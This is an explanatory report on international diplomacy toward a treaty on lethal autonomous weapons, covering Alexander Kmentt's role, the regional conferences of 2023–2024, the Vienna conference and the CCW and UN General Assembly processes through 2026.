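# Alexander Kmentt, the regional conferences and the coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons

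## Who is Alexander Kmentt, and why did states take autonomous weapons beyond the Geneva talks?

Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat who has spent much of his career on disarmament. He was one of the main figures behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and he now works for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's parties decide by consensus, and a handful of military powers have used that rule to hold off negotiations on new law.

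From 2023, governments also discussed autonomous weapons outside the Geneva talks. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone held regional conferences, Austria hosted a global one in Vienna in April 2024, and the UN General Assembly took up the subject. The Geneva talks continued at the same time, leading up to a conference of the CCW's parties in November 2026.

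### Kmentt's career

Kmentt trained as a lawyer and joined the Austrian foreign ministry in the 1990s. He was deputy head of Austria's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2000 to 2004, and from 2006 to 2011 he worked for the organisation that prepares for a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. He then ran the ministry's disarmament department from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2021, according to *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (UN Information Service in Geneva, 2025).

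In December 2014 he organised a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. He also developed what became the Humanitarian Pledge, which 135 states formally supported and which helped bring about the ban. The European Leadership Network, a group of security specialists, describes him in its profile *Alexander Kmentt* as one of the treaty's architects. He later wrote a book on how states achieved the treaty, and in June 2022 he presided over the first meeting of its parties.

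Kmentt was disarmament director when Austria introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and hosted the Vienna conference in 2024. The foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, opened the conference. Kmentt moderated a panel with Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, Christian Guillermet Fernández, and spoke at the close, according to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). He also read out the chair's summary, a text that a host issues on its own responsibility, according to the journal Ethik und Militär in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

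The Permanent Mission of Austria to the UN in Geneva (2025) welcomed Kmentt as its new ambassador on 1 December 2025, which put him in the city where the CCW's parties meet.

### What an autonomous weapon is

Most of the debate starts from the definition in the May 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and guards the laws of war. Under this definition, a person activates or launches an autonomous weapon, and the weapon then triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile". The person does not choose the specific target or the exact time or place of the strike, and may never know what the target was.

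Selection is the most important part of the definition. A missile that a soldier aims at a particular tank falls outside it, even if the missile steers itself, because a human has picked the target. Software that recommends targets to an officer who then decides is also excluded. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre on the law of armed conflict at West Point, makes both distinctions. The second is harder to enforce because an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds is still formally in charge. Austria (2025) warned at UN consultations in New York that rules must not allow states to get round them with nominal human input.

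For years states had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, or "LAWS". The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

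The group settled on a working description in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. A government therefore could not exempt a drone by calling autonomous targeting a secondary feature. The description excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen themselves, such as one identified formation. It still covers a system if personnel specify only a category of target and the machine decides which objects in that category to strike.

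### What a treaty would do

Most supporters of new law favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC proposes prohibiting systems whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and systems that apply force against people. For all other systems, it proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of their operation, and the situations in which they may be used, for instance only where no civilians are present. Humans would have to supervise these systems and be able to step in and switch them off.

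Others draw the first tier more narrowly. Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes it as a ban on systems that no one can use in accordance with the laws of war. The difference matters for a weapon such as a gun at the edge of a military zone that detects and fires at intruders by itself. The ICRC's version would outlaw the gun because its targets are human. Under the narrower version, its owner could argue that the gun complies because no civilians ever enter the zone. Kmentt thought the chair's draft of November 2024 came close to agreed rules on human control but did not deal effectively with weapons aimed at people.

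States also disagree about how much control is enough. Some speak of "meaningful human control", others of "appropriate human judgement", and they differ over how predictable a system has to be. Russia maintains that existing law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Austria responds that the laws of war were written for humans, and that the rules will diverge if each state is left to translate them for machines. States are supposed to review new weapons for legality before using them, but Austria's delegation pointed out in New York that the effectiveness of such a review depends on how specific the rules are.

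### How the CCW works

The CCW is a general treaty with separate protocols attached, each on a type of weapon. Existing protocols cover incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Any party may propose a further protocol, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would take the form of a protocol.

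The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) also lists the 67 of 193 UN member states that are not parties, four of which have signed but not joined. Many of them are African, Caribbean or Pacific countries. In South-East Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Myanmar and Brunei have not joined, and Viet Nam has only signed.

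The work on autonomous weapons began with three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. The parties to the CCW then created the Group of Governmental Experts at their 2016 Review Conference, one of the meetings where they review progress and set new mandates. Every party may take part in the group, and other states, the ICRC and campaigners attend as observers. The group cannot adopt a treaty. It discusses, drafts and reports to the parties, who decide what happens next. In its last three years it had ten days of formal meetings a year.

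For a treaty to be adopted, therefore, the group must agree on its report, and the parties must agree on a mandate to negotiate and then on the protocol itself. Each decision requires consensus, so a single state can stop the process at any stage by objecting. A state can also let a text through while reserving its position. Türkiye did so in September 2026, when it said it was ready to join consensus on the group's final report but put on record that the work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, the diplomats' term for a treaty or protocol.

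The group produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, one of which was that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2021, Russia and other opponents prevented the group from submitting a report on that year's meetings, according to the Arms Control Association in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, and the Review Conference that December ended without any step towards negotiations. At the same conference, Russia and Cuba used the consensus rule to block even informal consultations on the protocol on incendiary weapons, which Ireland had proposed with wide support, as Human Rights Watch reported in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

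In a March 2023 article for Just Security, *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch named India, Russia and the United States as the states that had most consistently resisted a treaty. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty, so the article gives one side's account. There is little dispute about Russia's position, since its delegate told the CCW's parties in September 2026 that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. The United States took a different course in February 2023, when it proposed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, with guidelines that would not be legally binding.

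Later in 2023 the parties gave the experts the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty keep working on the same text and postponed the question that divided them.

### The case for more than one forum

Kmentt explained why he worked outside the CCW as well as within it in remarks for the 13–14 April 2026 meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among South-East Asian states and their partners. "One single forum is not enough", Kmentt (2026) argued in the text published in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*. Austria was therefore also active in the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council.

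Part of the case for going beyond Geneva is that many states are missing from the talks there. The CCW lacks universal membership, "in particular in your region", as Kmentt told his South-East Asian audience, and some member states lack the capacity to follow the discussions. A year earlier, he had written that many countries of the Global South were notably absent from the experts' group. Few states can build weapons of mass destruction, but manufacturers will sell autonomous weapons at relatively low prices, and these will spread easily to countries that had no part in developing them. Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, so a debate there would, in Kmentt's word, "democratize" the discussion.

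He also objected to what the Geneva talks leave out. They concentrate on the laws of war, which apply in armed conflict. But police forces and border guards may also use autonomous weapons, and human rights law sets stricter limits on killing in those settings. Austria had asked in New York which human rights concerns would remain even if the CCW adopted a full two-tier treaty. The talks also neglect proliferation to armed groups and criminal organisations. The Austrian delegation asked whether export controls could deal with this or whether states would have to act while the weapons were still in development. Another neglected subject is the risk of escalation. Militaries want autonomy for its speed, but two autonomous systems reacting to each other could widen a clash before anyone had time to look for a way to end it.

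General Assembly resolutions had one more use for Kmentt, which was pressure. They told the experts' group that the wider world expected results.

A counterargument is that the CCW already has the right members. Of the ten countries that Docherty and Wareham listed as investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons, all but Iran are CCW parties. A General Assembly majority can adopt a text over the objections of such states but cannot make them obey it, and governments hesitate to accept limits that their rivals may ignore. In September 2026 the United Kingdom called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject because it draws on legal, military and technical expertise. Russia said that discussion in other forums would be counterproductive. Both statements are in the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

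Parallel meetings could also divide the effort. Kmentt's point about capacity can be used against them too, because a small foreign ministry that cannot staff one set of talks may not welcome a second, although it probably already has diplomats in New York. Austria replied that the New York consultations served as a "bridge" to Geneva. In den Bosch briefed the participants, and Kmentt said the consultations gave the chair a more diverse range of views to take back to Geneva.

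Kmentt had answered the argument about military powers in his 2025 article. He argued that the rules under discussion would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with existing law, so a state that refuses to accept the rules until every rival does is tolerating systems it believes to be unlawful, whether its own or its adversaries'. He also doubted that weapons beyond human control offered much military advantage, and thought that insisting on unanimity guaranteed a standstill. This is a good answer to governments that already accept his premise, including the Western states he was mainly addressing. It is less useful to a government that expects its enemy to field such weapons regardless, because it doesn't explain what a treaty would do about that.

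Some advocates had given up on the CCW. Docherty and Wareham wanted states to work outside it, either through an independent process like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions or through the General Assembly. At the Vienna conference, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with AI risks, called the CCW process "a dead end", as the Arms Control Association reported in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*.

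In 2025 Kmentt questioned whether it had been wise to place the subject in the CCW, and suspected that a few states had favoured it because they knew how easily they could block progress there. But his first priority was still for the group of experts to finish its work successfully. In April 2026 he told the ASEAN meeting that the group was close to finishing, and hoped that its text would be "the basis for future negotiations".

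By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members, which would have been enough to win a vote.

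## What did the regional conferences agree, and how were they connected with Vienna?

The regional conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone each ended with a joint call for a treaty. The other two, in Luxembourg and the Philippines, produced no joint text. Austria's conference in Vienna came last, in April 2024, and an Austrian diplomat described it as the culmination of the series. The hosts' accounts suggest that each country had its own reasons for holding a meeting.

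### Costa Rica

The Costa Rican government organised the first conference with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation. In 2021 three ministries and FUNPADEM had launched a national campaign for "a country free of autonomous weapons". Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, credited the government with the initiative in *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), and linked it to Costa Rica's standing as a democracy without an army. FUNPADEM also has ties to the foreign ministry. Its board president, Carlos Rivera Bianchini, was deputy foreign minister from 1986 to 1990, according to a conference programme from INEW (2025), a network concerned with explosive weapons.

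The conference took place on 23 and 24 February 2023 in La Ribera de Belén, near San José. Docherty and Wareham reported in Just Security that thirteen countries from other regions sent observers, including Austria, Russia and the United States. The Philippines was also an observer. Its delegate congratulated Costa Rica on the initiative in a statement that the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs published as *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*. The Philippines held its own meeting ten months later.

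The conference produced the Belén Communiqué. According to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*, the states promised to promote the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument and to work towards common positions for it. They also promised to keep cooperating with international organisations, campaigners and academics, and to continue their discussions in order to make recommendations in the CCW and elsewhere.

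The communiqué did not settle where negotiations should take place. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, acknowledged that the communiqué lacked a roadmap. The organisation still thought the communiqué was important because it normalised political work outside the CCW and involved Caribbean states that had no seat there.

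*NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (Scoop, 2023) lists 29 Latin American and Caribbean states that took part in the meeting and attributes the communiqué to 33, which is the number of independent states in the region. The four not listed as attending are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and it is unclear how they gave their support. Docherty and Wareham wrote more cautiously that "over 30 States" had adopted the text. Probably 29 governments from the region attended, and the communiqué then counted as the position of all 33.

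A month later in Santo Domingo, heads of state and government from the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain and Portugal, restated the Belén commitments. The Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023) gave the position more political weight, because delegates, not leaders, had agreed the original. But its wording was slightly weaker, since the leaders promised to promote "negotiation" of a treaty without the word "urgent".

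### Luxembourg

Luxembourg's conference, on 25 and 26 April 2023, was meant to help the country develop its own position on autonomous weapons, according to its Directorate of Defence's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference* (2023), although Austria later counted it among the regional conferences. The government had set up a working group of several ministries in July 2022 to develop that position. The directorate hosted the conference on the initiative of the defence minister, François Bausch, and anyone could attend free of charge.

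Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave the keynote. Five panels then covered politics, military uses, regulation, technology and ethics. Speakers came from governments, the technology industry, research institutes and campaign groups. Christian Guillermet Fernández, then Costa Rica's vice-minister for multilateral affairs, argued that a treaty would require a strong consensus on human control. Article 36's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference 2023* (2023) called the meeting "less ambitious" than Belén.

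The Luxembourg conference produced no joint text and committed no state to anything. Chronicle.lu reported that the working group later issued recommendations for Luxembourg itself, including national guidelines and a permanent ethics committee.

### Trinidad and Tobago

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional bloc, approached autonomous weapons partly as a crime problem. Its Implementation Agency for Crime and Security hosted a conference in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023 with the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general. Stop Killer Robots and its member Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, were partners in the event. CARICOM had already held a workshop on the subject that July, which the Jamaica Observer covered in *Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* (2023).

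Delegates from CARICOM governments attended, along with officials from observer countries, the Caribbean Court of Justice and the Regional Security System, according to CARICOM (2023). Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in New York, was one of the opening speakers.

The resulting CARICOM Declaration went further than the Belén text in describing the treaty that states wanted. The states undertook to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" an instrument that would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons capable of using force without meaningful human control, as well as weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It would regulate other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes the passage.

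This closely follows the ICRC's proposal. Sophie Orr, the ICRC's regional director, had set out the same two prohibitions at the conference and urged the delegates to agree a strong declaration. *Regulating autonomous weapons* (Orr, 2023), the published speech, also lists other texts from the Americas that year: a resolution of the Organization of American States, a communiqué of the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. By September, the Caribbean states were joining a regional effort that already extended well beyond the Belén meeting.

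### The Philippines

The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs organised the Manila Meeting with the defence ministry and a non-governmental organisation, Nonviolence International Southeast Asia. It traced the meeting to President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s speech at the UN in September 2022, in which he called for rules to prevent the weaponisation of new technologies. On its event page, the department cited the conferences in Costa Rica and Luxembourg and argued that the debate needed Indo-Pacific views as well.

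Representatives of 24 Indo-Pacific states, five observer states and 16 civil society organisations met on 13 and 14 December 2023, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023). On the opening day, the department had put the number of countries at more than 30.

The meeting issued no communiqué, and the host had not sought one. "The goal is not to speak in one voice," the foreign secretary, Enrique Manalo, told the delegates. According to his published speech, *Welcome Remarks*, the Philippines and fourteen other countries had proposed a draft CCW protocol outlawing fully autonomous weapons, and the Philippines regarded negotiations on that draft as a workable route to a treaty by 2026. But it did not ask the other participants to endorse the draft. The ministry planned to publish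 a report of their views instead.

Some of those views were specific to the region. Palau's vice-president, Uduch Sengebau Senior, warned that the weapons might damage the marine environment, an obvious concern for a small island state. The Philippines took this and other concerns to a side event at the Geneva talks on 4 March 2024, with speakers from Pakistan, Singapore and Switzerland. According to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Elevates Voices from Indo-Pacific on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), participants also saw a need to raise the subject with countries outside the CCW.

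### Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone hosted the last regional conference in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024, for members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In the *Keynote Address*, President Julius Maada Bio (2024) called it the first African regional gathering on autonomous weapons. He credited Sierra Leone's diplomatic mission in Geneva with leading the work and thanked a civil society partner, the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law. Government officials, heads of regional institutions and campaigners attended.

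Lansana Gberie, Sierra Leone's ambassador in Geneva, was the chief organiser. In an interview with Ighobor (2024), published as *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa*, he said that some ECOWAS members had not joined the CCW or taken part in the global discussions, and that the conference brought them into the discussion.

In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the representatives promised to support urgent negotiation of a treaty, to advance common positions through regional cooperation, and to work with civil society and other outside bodies. They also endorsed a process for reaching a common regional position, which implies that they did not consider the communiqué a finished one.

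The West African communiqué cites a 2021 statement in which the African Group at the Geneva talks had already called for a treaty. It also cites a resolution from the same year by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights on the need for human control.

### How the three texts compare

| | Belén, February 2023 | CARICOM, September 2023 | Freetown, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a treaty | Promote "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations | Collaborate on efforts to negotiate one; calls for its "urgent pursuit" | Support "urgent negotiation" of one, with specific prohibitions and regulations |
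| Human control | "Paramount", to prevent further dehumanisation of war and keep people and states accountable | Indispensable; the treaty should ban uncontrollable weapons that use force without it | "Critical" for meeting ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations |
| Regional concerns | Latin America and the Caribbean as a Zone of Peace | Criminals and terrorists, policing, border security, discrimination | Armed groups, trafficking, an arms race, harm to regional integration |
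| Forum | The CCW and others | The UN General Assembly and other inclusive forums | No forum chosen |

All three are political texts. They commit governments to support or promote negotiations, which leaves each government free to decide how much effort to make.

The texts differ most on weapons aimed at people, which only the CARICOM Declaration would ban outright. The Freetown text calls for "specific prohibitions" without listing them, so a West African government could support either the ICRC's broad ban or a narrower one. The Belén text is just as open. This probably made both communiqués easier to adopt, but it left negotiators with the difficult question of how broad the ban should be.

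The Caribbean and West African texts also cover dangers outside the battlefield. In Port of Spain, states worried about gangs obtaining the weapons and about police and border forces using them. The Freetown communiqué connects autonomous weapons with the illegal arms trade, which had already worsened conflict and terrorism in West Africa. Kmentt later accused the Geneva talks of neglecting these subjects, among others. The declarations gave his complaint some support from governments that expected the weapons to harm their own countries.

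### The Vienna conference

Austria's two-day conference opened on 29 April 2024, eleven days after the Freetown conference closed. The Austrian government's *UNGA Resolution 78/241, Submission by Austria* (2024) reports more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states, and calls the conference the largest gathering so far on autonomous weapons. On 17 April, the day the Freetown conference began, the Austrian parliament had adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a treaty.

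The regional hosts featured prominently in the programme published by Reaching Critical Will. The foreign ministers of Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, Arnoldo André Tinoco and Timothy Musa Kabba, spoke on the two high-level panels. Austria also moderated the expert panels jointly with regional hosts. A Sierra Leonean diplomat co-moderated the panel on law and accountability, and a Philippine official co-moderated the one on human dignity. Kmentt and Guillermet Fernández, by then an ambassador, moderated a panel on how the handling of autonomous weapons would shape later relations between people and technology. Its speakers included Patricia Lewis of the research institute Chatham House and Thompson Chengeta, a legal scholar on the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisory board. Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago had no moderators, but both made statements from the floor.

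In his summary as chair, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Schallenberg found a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, which includes a ban on systems that states cannot use lawfully or that are ethically unacceptable. The summary also affirmed a commitment to work urgently for an international legal instrument, and Stop Killer Robots made this the headline of its account, *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024).

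The commitment did not come from all 144 states. Delegates did not negotiate the summary, which the Austrian Foreign Ministry (2024) called the "conference chair's outcome document" in its programme. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* explained that Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary's "key points". A government could therefore attend without endorsing anything. The United States, China and Russia all spoke at the conference, but their presence doesn't count as support for a treaty.

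*AI and autonomous weapons systems* (Linney and Tang, 2024), from the peacebuilding organisation Saferworld, was less upbeat than the chair's account. It found widespread agreement on the risks and the need for regulation, but "radically divergent views" on what form regulation should take. Some participants still doubted that new law was necessary. Both accounts can be right if the convergence was among supporters of a treaty, but it was Austria that called the convergence "strong", and the participants did not record that as their position.

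Austria nevertheless made use of the Vienna summary, sending it to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting governments' views for a report. A document from the experts' group at the Geneva talks (United Nations, 2024) also cites the summary, along with the Freetown communiqué.

### How far Austria coordinated the meetings

Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who worked on the subject in Geneva, wrote in Ethik und Militär that Vienna was the "culmination of a series of regional conferences". Vienna did come after them, and Article 36 was already presenting Vienna as the next step when it reported on Freetown. But this doesn't mean that Austria planned the earlier meetings. In its submission to the UN, Austria says that Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone organised them, and praises their "regional leadership".

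The hosts' accounts support this. CARICOM's list of opening speakers includes a Costa Rican but no Austrian. Neither Bio's speech nor the Freetown communiqué mentions Austria, although both acknowledge the earlier work in Latin America and the Caribbean. Austria's clearest presence at a regional conference was as one of the thirteen observers at Belén. The hosts named their organisers and partners but not their funders, so Austrian funding is possible, but nothing they published suggests it.

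Austria had more influence through the UN. The Belén Communiqué refers to an October 2022 joint statement on autonomous weapons that Austria delivered in the General Assembly on behalf of 70 states. In autumn 2023 Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone were among the ten countries that introduced the first General Assembly resolution on the subject together with Austria, as Kmentt told the ASEAN Regional Forum. Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago were not in that group.

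The resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views, which gave the later conferences something to work towards. Manalo hoped that the Manila Meeting would help governments prepare theirs. Gberie called the Freetown conference a response to the resolution. Bio traced it instead to the Secretary-General's policy brief of July 2023, which had called for a treaty by 2026, but also cited the resolution's request for views as one reason for the meeting. Bio claimed a "pivotal role" for Sierra Leone in drafting the resolution, so Austria was not solely responsible for the resolution's influence on the conferences.

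Governments that draft a resolution together are in regular contact, so their diplomats probably discussed each other's conferences. The short gap between Freetown and Vienna may well have been deliberate. But none of this shows that Austria set the agenda at Freetown or Manila, or contributed to any of the three regional texts.

Costa Rica has a better claim to have connected the meetings. Guillermet Fernández and Chan presented the communiqué at Belén. Guillermet Fernández then spoke in Luxembourg and moderated in Vienna, while Chan addressed the Caribbean conference. Bio said Costa Rica led the Latin American effort that had encouraged Sierra Leone. Costa Rica also had close ties with Austria. Vindobona's *Austria and Costa Rica Strengthen Cooperation in the Field of Disarmament* reports that the two countries had been strategic partners since 2021, though their joint projects were in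 environmental protection, education and science, and that their foreign ministers met just before the Vienna conference to discuss disarmament.

In den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva experts, told the Vienna conference that the regional meetings had been "of immense value" because states had shared knowledge and found common ground (the Dutch government's *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*). In den Bosch expected more such conferences, and regional discussions did continue. In April 2026, Kmentt addressed an ASEAN Regional Forum meeting hosted again by the Philippines, this time with Australia and New Zealand.

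## How did the coalition carry its demand into the United Nations, and what came of it?

The regional declarations committed governments to promote a treaty, but negotiations could begin only if a wider group of states agreed. Supporters sought that agreement in the General Assembly and the CCW. In November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

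### The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots

Neither organisation has a vote at the UN, so both must persuade governments. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger (2023) urged the states meeting in Costa Rica to commit to negotiating and adopting a treaty. She repeated the ICRC's call for bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, and reminded them that Latin American and Caribbean states had helped to stop weaker standards in the CCW from undermining the ban on cluster munitions. The Belén Communiqué contained neither of the bans she asked for.

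The ICRC has also made joint appeals with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In October 2023 he and Spoljaric Egger called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They renewed the call on 25 August 2026, six days before the Geneva experts began their last session. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They also called the experts' work an "ideal basis" for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC was thus willing to start from the experts' draft, although it lacked one of the ICRC's two main demands, a ban on weapons aimed at people.

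Stop Killer Robots gathered its members in San José from 20 to 22 February 2023, and the government conference opened nearby the next day. According to Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who took part, the campaign invited Guillermet Fernández and representatives of several other states to its closing session, and Costa Rica let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the government conference. Docherty spoke at both meetings and presented the case for negotiating outside the CCW.

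By then the campaign had added to its original demand for a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control. It also wanted a ban on weapons that target people and rules for all other autonomous weapons, which brought it close to the ICRC's position. Kantack gives the campaign much of the credit for the 86 states that supported a treaty in early 2023, though she had worked on the campaign for years and was hardly neutral.

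By August 2026 the campaign was asking governments to take specific steps. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asked them to defend the Geneva draft against cuts, announce in the First Committee that they intended to negotiate, and adopt a one-year negotiating mandate in November. The campaign considered the choice of forum less important than getting started. Its monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, records each government's position and produces many of the figures for state support.

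### The General Assembly resolutions

In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The statement showed which governments agreed without giving anyone a task, but the resolutions that followed assigned some modest ones.

In November 2023, the First Committee approved the first resolution, which included a request for governments' views, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. A second Austrian-led resolution, which provided for informal consultations in New York, passed in November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions.

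Delegates from 96 states, just under half the UN's membership, attended the consultations in May 2025. Marit Seyer spoke for the campaign's Austrian branch (*Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS*, 2025). She praised Austria's Vienna conference and the three regional declarations, and thanked governments on several continents for their own initiatives. She then asked states to meet again under the General Assembly and prepare a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

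The 2025 resolution included neither request. Austria tabled the text with 30 co-sponsors, and the First Committee adopted it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Four of the five regional hosts co-sponsored it. Trinidad and Tobago had joined Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, but Luxembourg still had not.

According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the resolution called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the experts' set of elements, "with a view to future negotiation". It noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, but the General Assembly did not make that demand itself. The resolution encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not arrange any. The campaign called this "extremely disappointing" and described the resolution as a modest attempt to support the Geneva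 experts without prejudging their result.

Austria wanted a treaty as much as the campaign did, but it was also looking for votes. The resolution's mild wording allowed governments that were undecided about a treaty to support it. But the wording also meant that the vote gave nobody a mandate to negotiate, and the decision remained with the CCW.

In October 2026, 163 states supported the fourth resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was one fewer than had voted for the first resolution three years earlier.

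### Brazil, the African Group and the Geneva text

Brazil led the main push for negotiations within the CCW. In September 2025 it delivered a joint statement for 42 countries at the experts' session in Geneva, saying that they considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and were ready to begin. By November, 44 states had signed a working paper that made the same case. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the signatories included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that the weapons could harm most.

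Brazil delivered an updated statement on behalf of 47 countries at the experts' final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The African Group, which had supported a binding instrument in March, now called the draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Lex International, a Geneva-based funder of policy work, named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leading the effort to start talks in November. Austria was also prominent; only Russia spoke more often at the March session, by Automated Decision Research's count.

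Of the 26 countries that spoke most in March, 13 favoured a binding instrument, eight did not and five had declared no position. Most supporters of a treaty spoke much less. The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, puts the number of opponents worldwide at about a dozen, so opponents had a much larger share of the debate in Geneva than of the UN's membership.

The experts' working method also gave opponents leverage. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS listed passages on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", but no passage was final until the group had agreed on the whole text. Any delegation could therefore reopen an agreed passage in the last week, and several did. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

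The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the parts that describe the weapons, require human control and judgement, and restrict systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. But Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only the laws of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general.

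These cuts directly affected the ICRC's demand for a ban on unpredictable weapons. Brazil regretted that the report did not even recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. In den Bosch could still cite a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons can be understood, which partly addresses the same concern. Brazil, Austria, Cuba and Human Rights Watch nevertheless accepted the weakened report as a basis for negotiations.

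### What governments wanted from the Review Conference

The CCW's parties met the following week to prepare for November, and the United Nations transcript of the meeting shows wide disagreement. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes. Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the Philippines also asked for a negotiating mandate. Panama suggested that if the conference merely renewed the old mandate, the experts should meet for no more than five days.

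Peru's ambassador was to chair the conference committee that would deal with autonomous weapons. Speaking for itself, Peru wanted a mandate to turn the areas of agreement into more specific provisions, including on which systems to prohibit and which to regulate. It acknowledged that states disagreed about the legal nature of the result, and wanted the mandate to be bold enough to make progress but balanced enough to win broad support.

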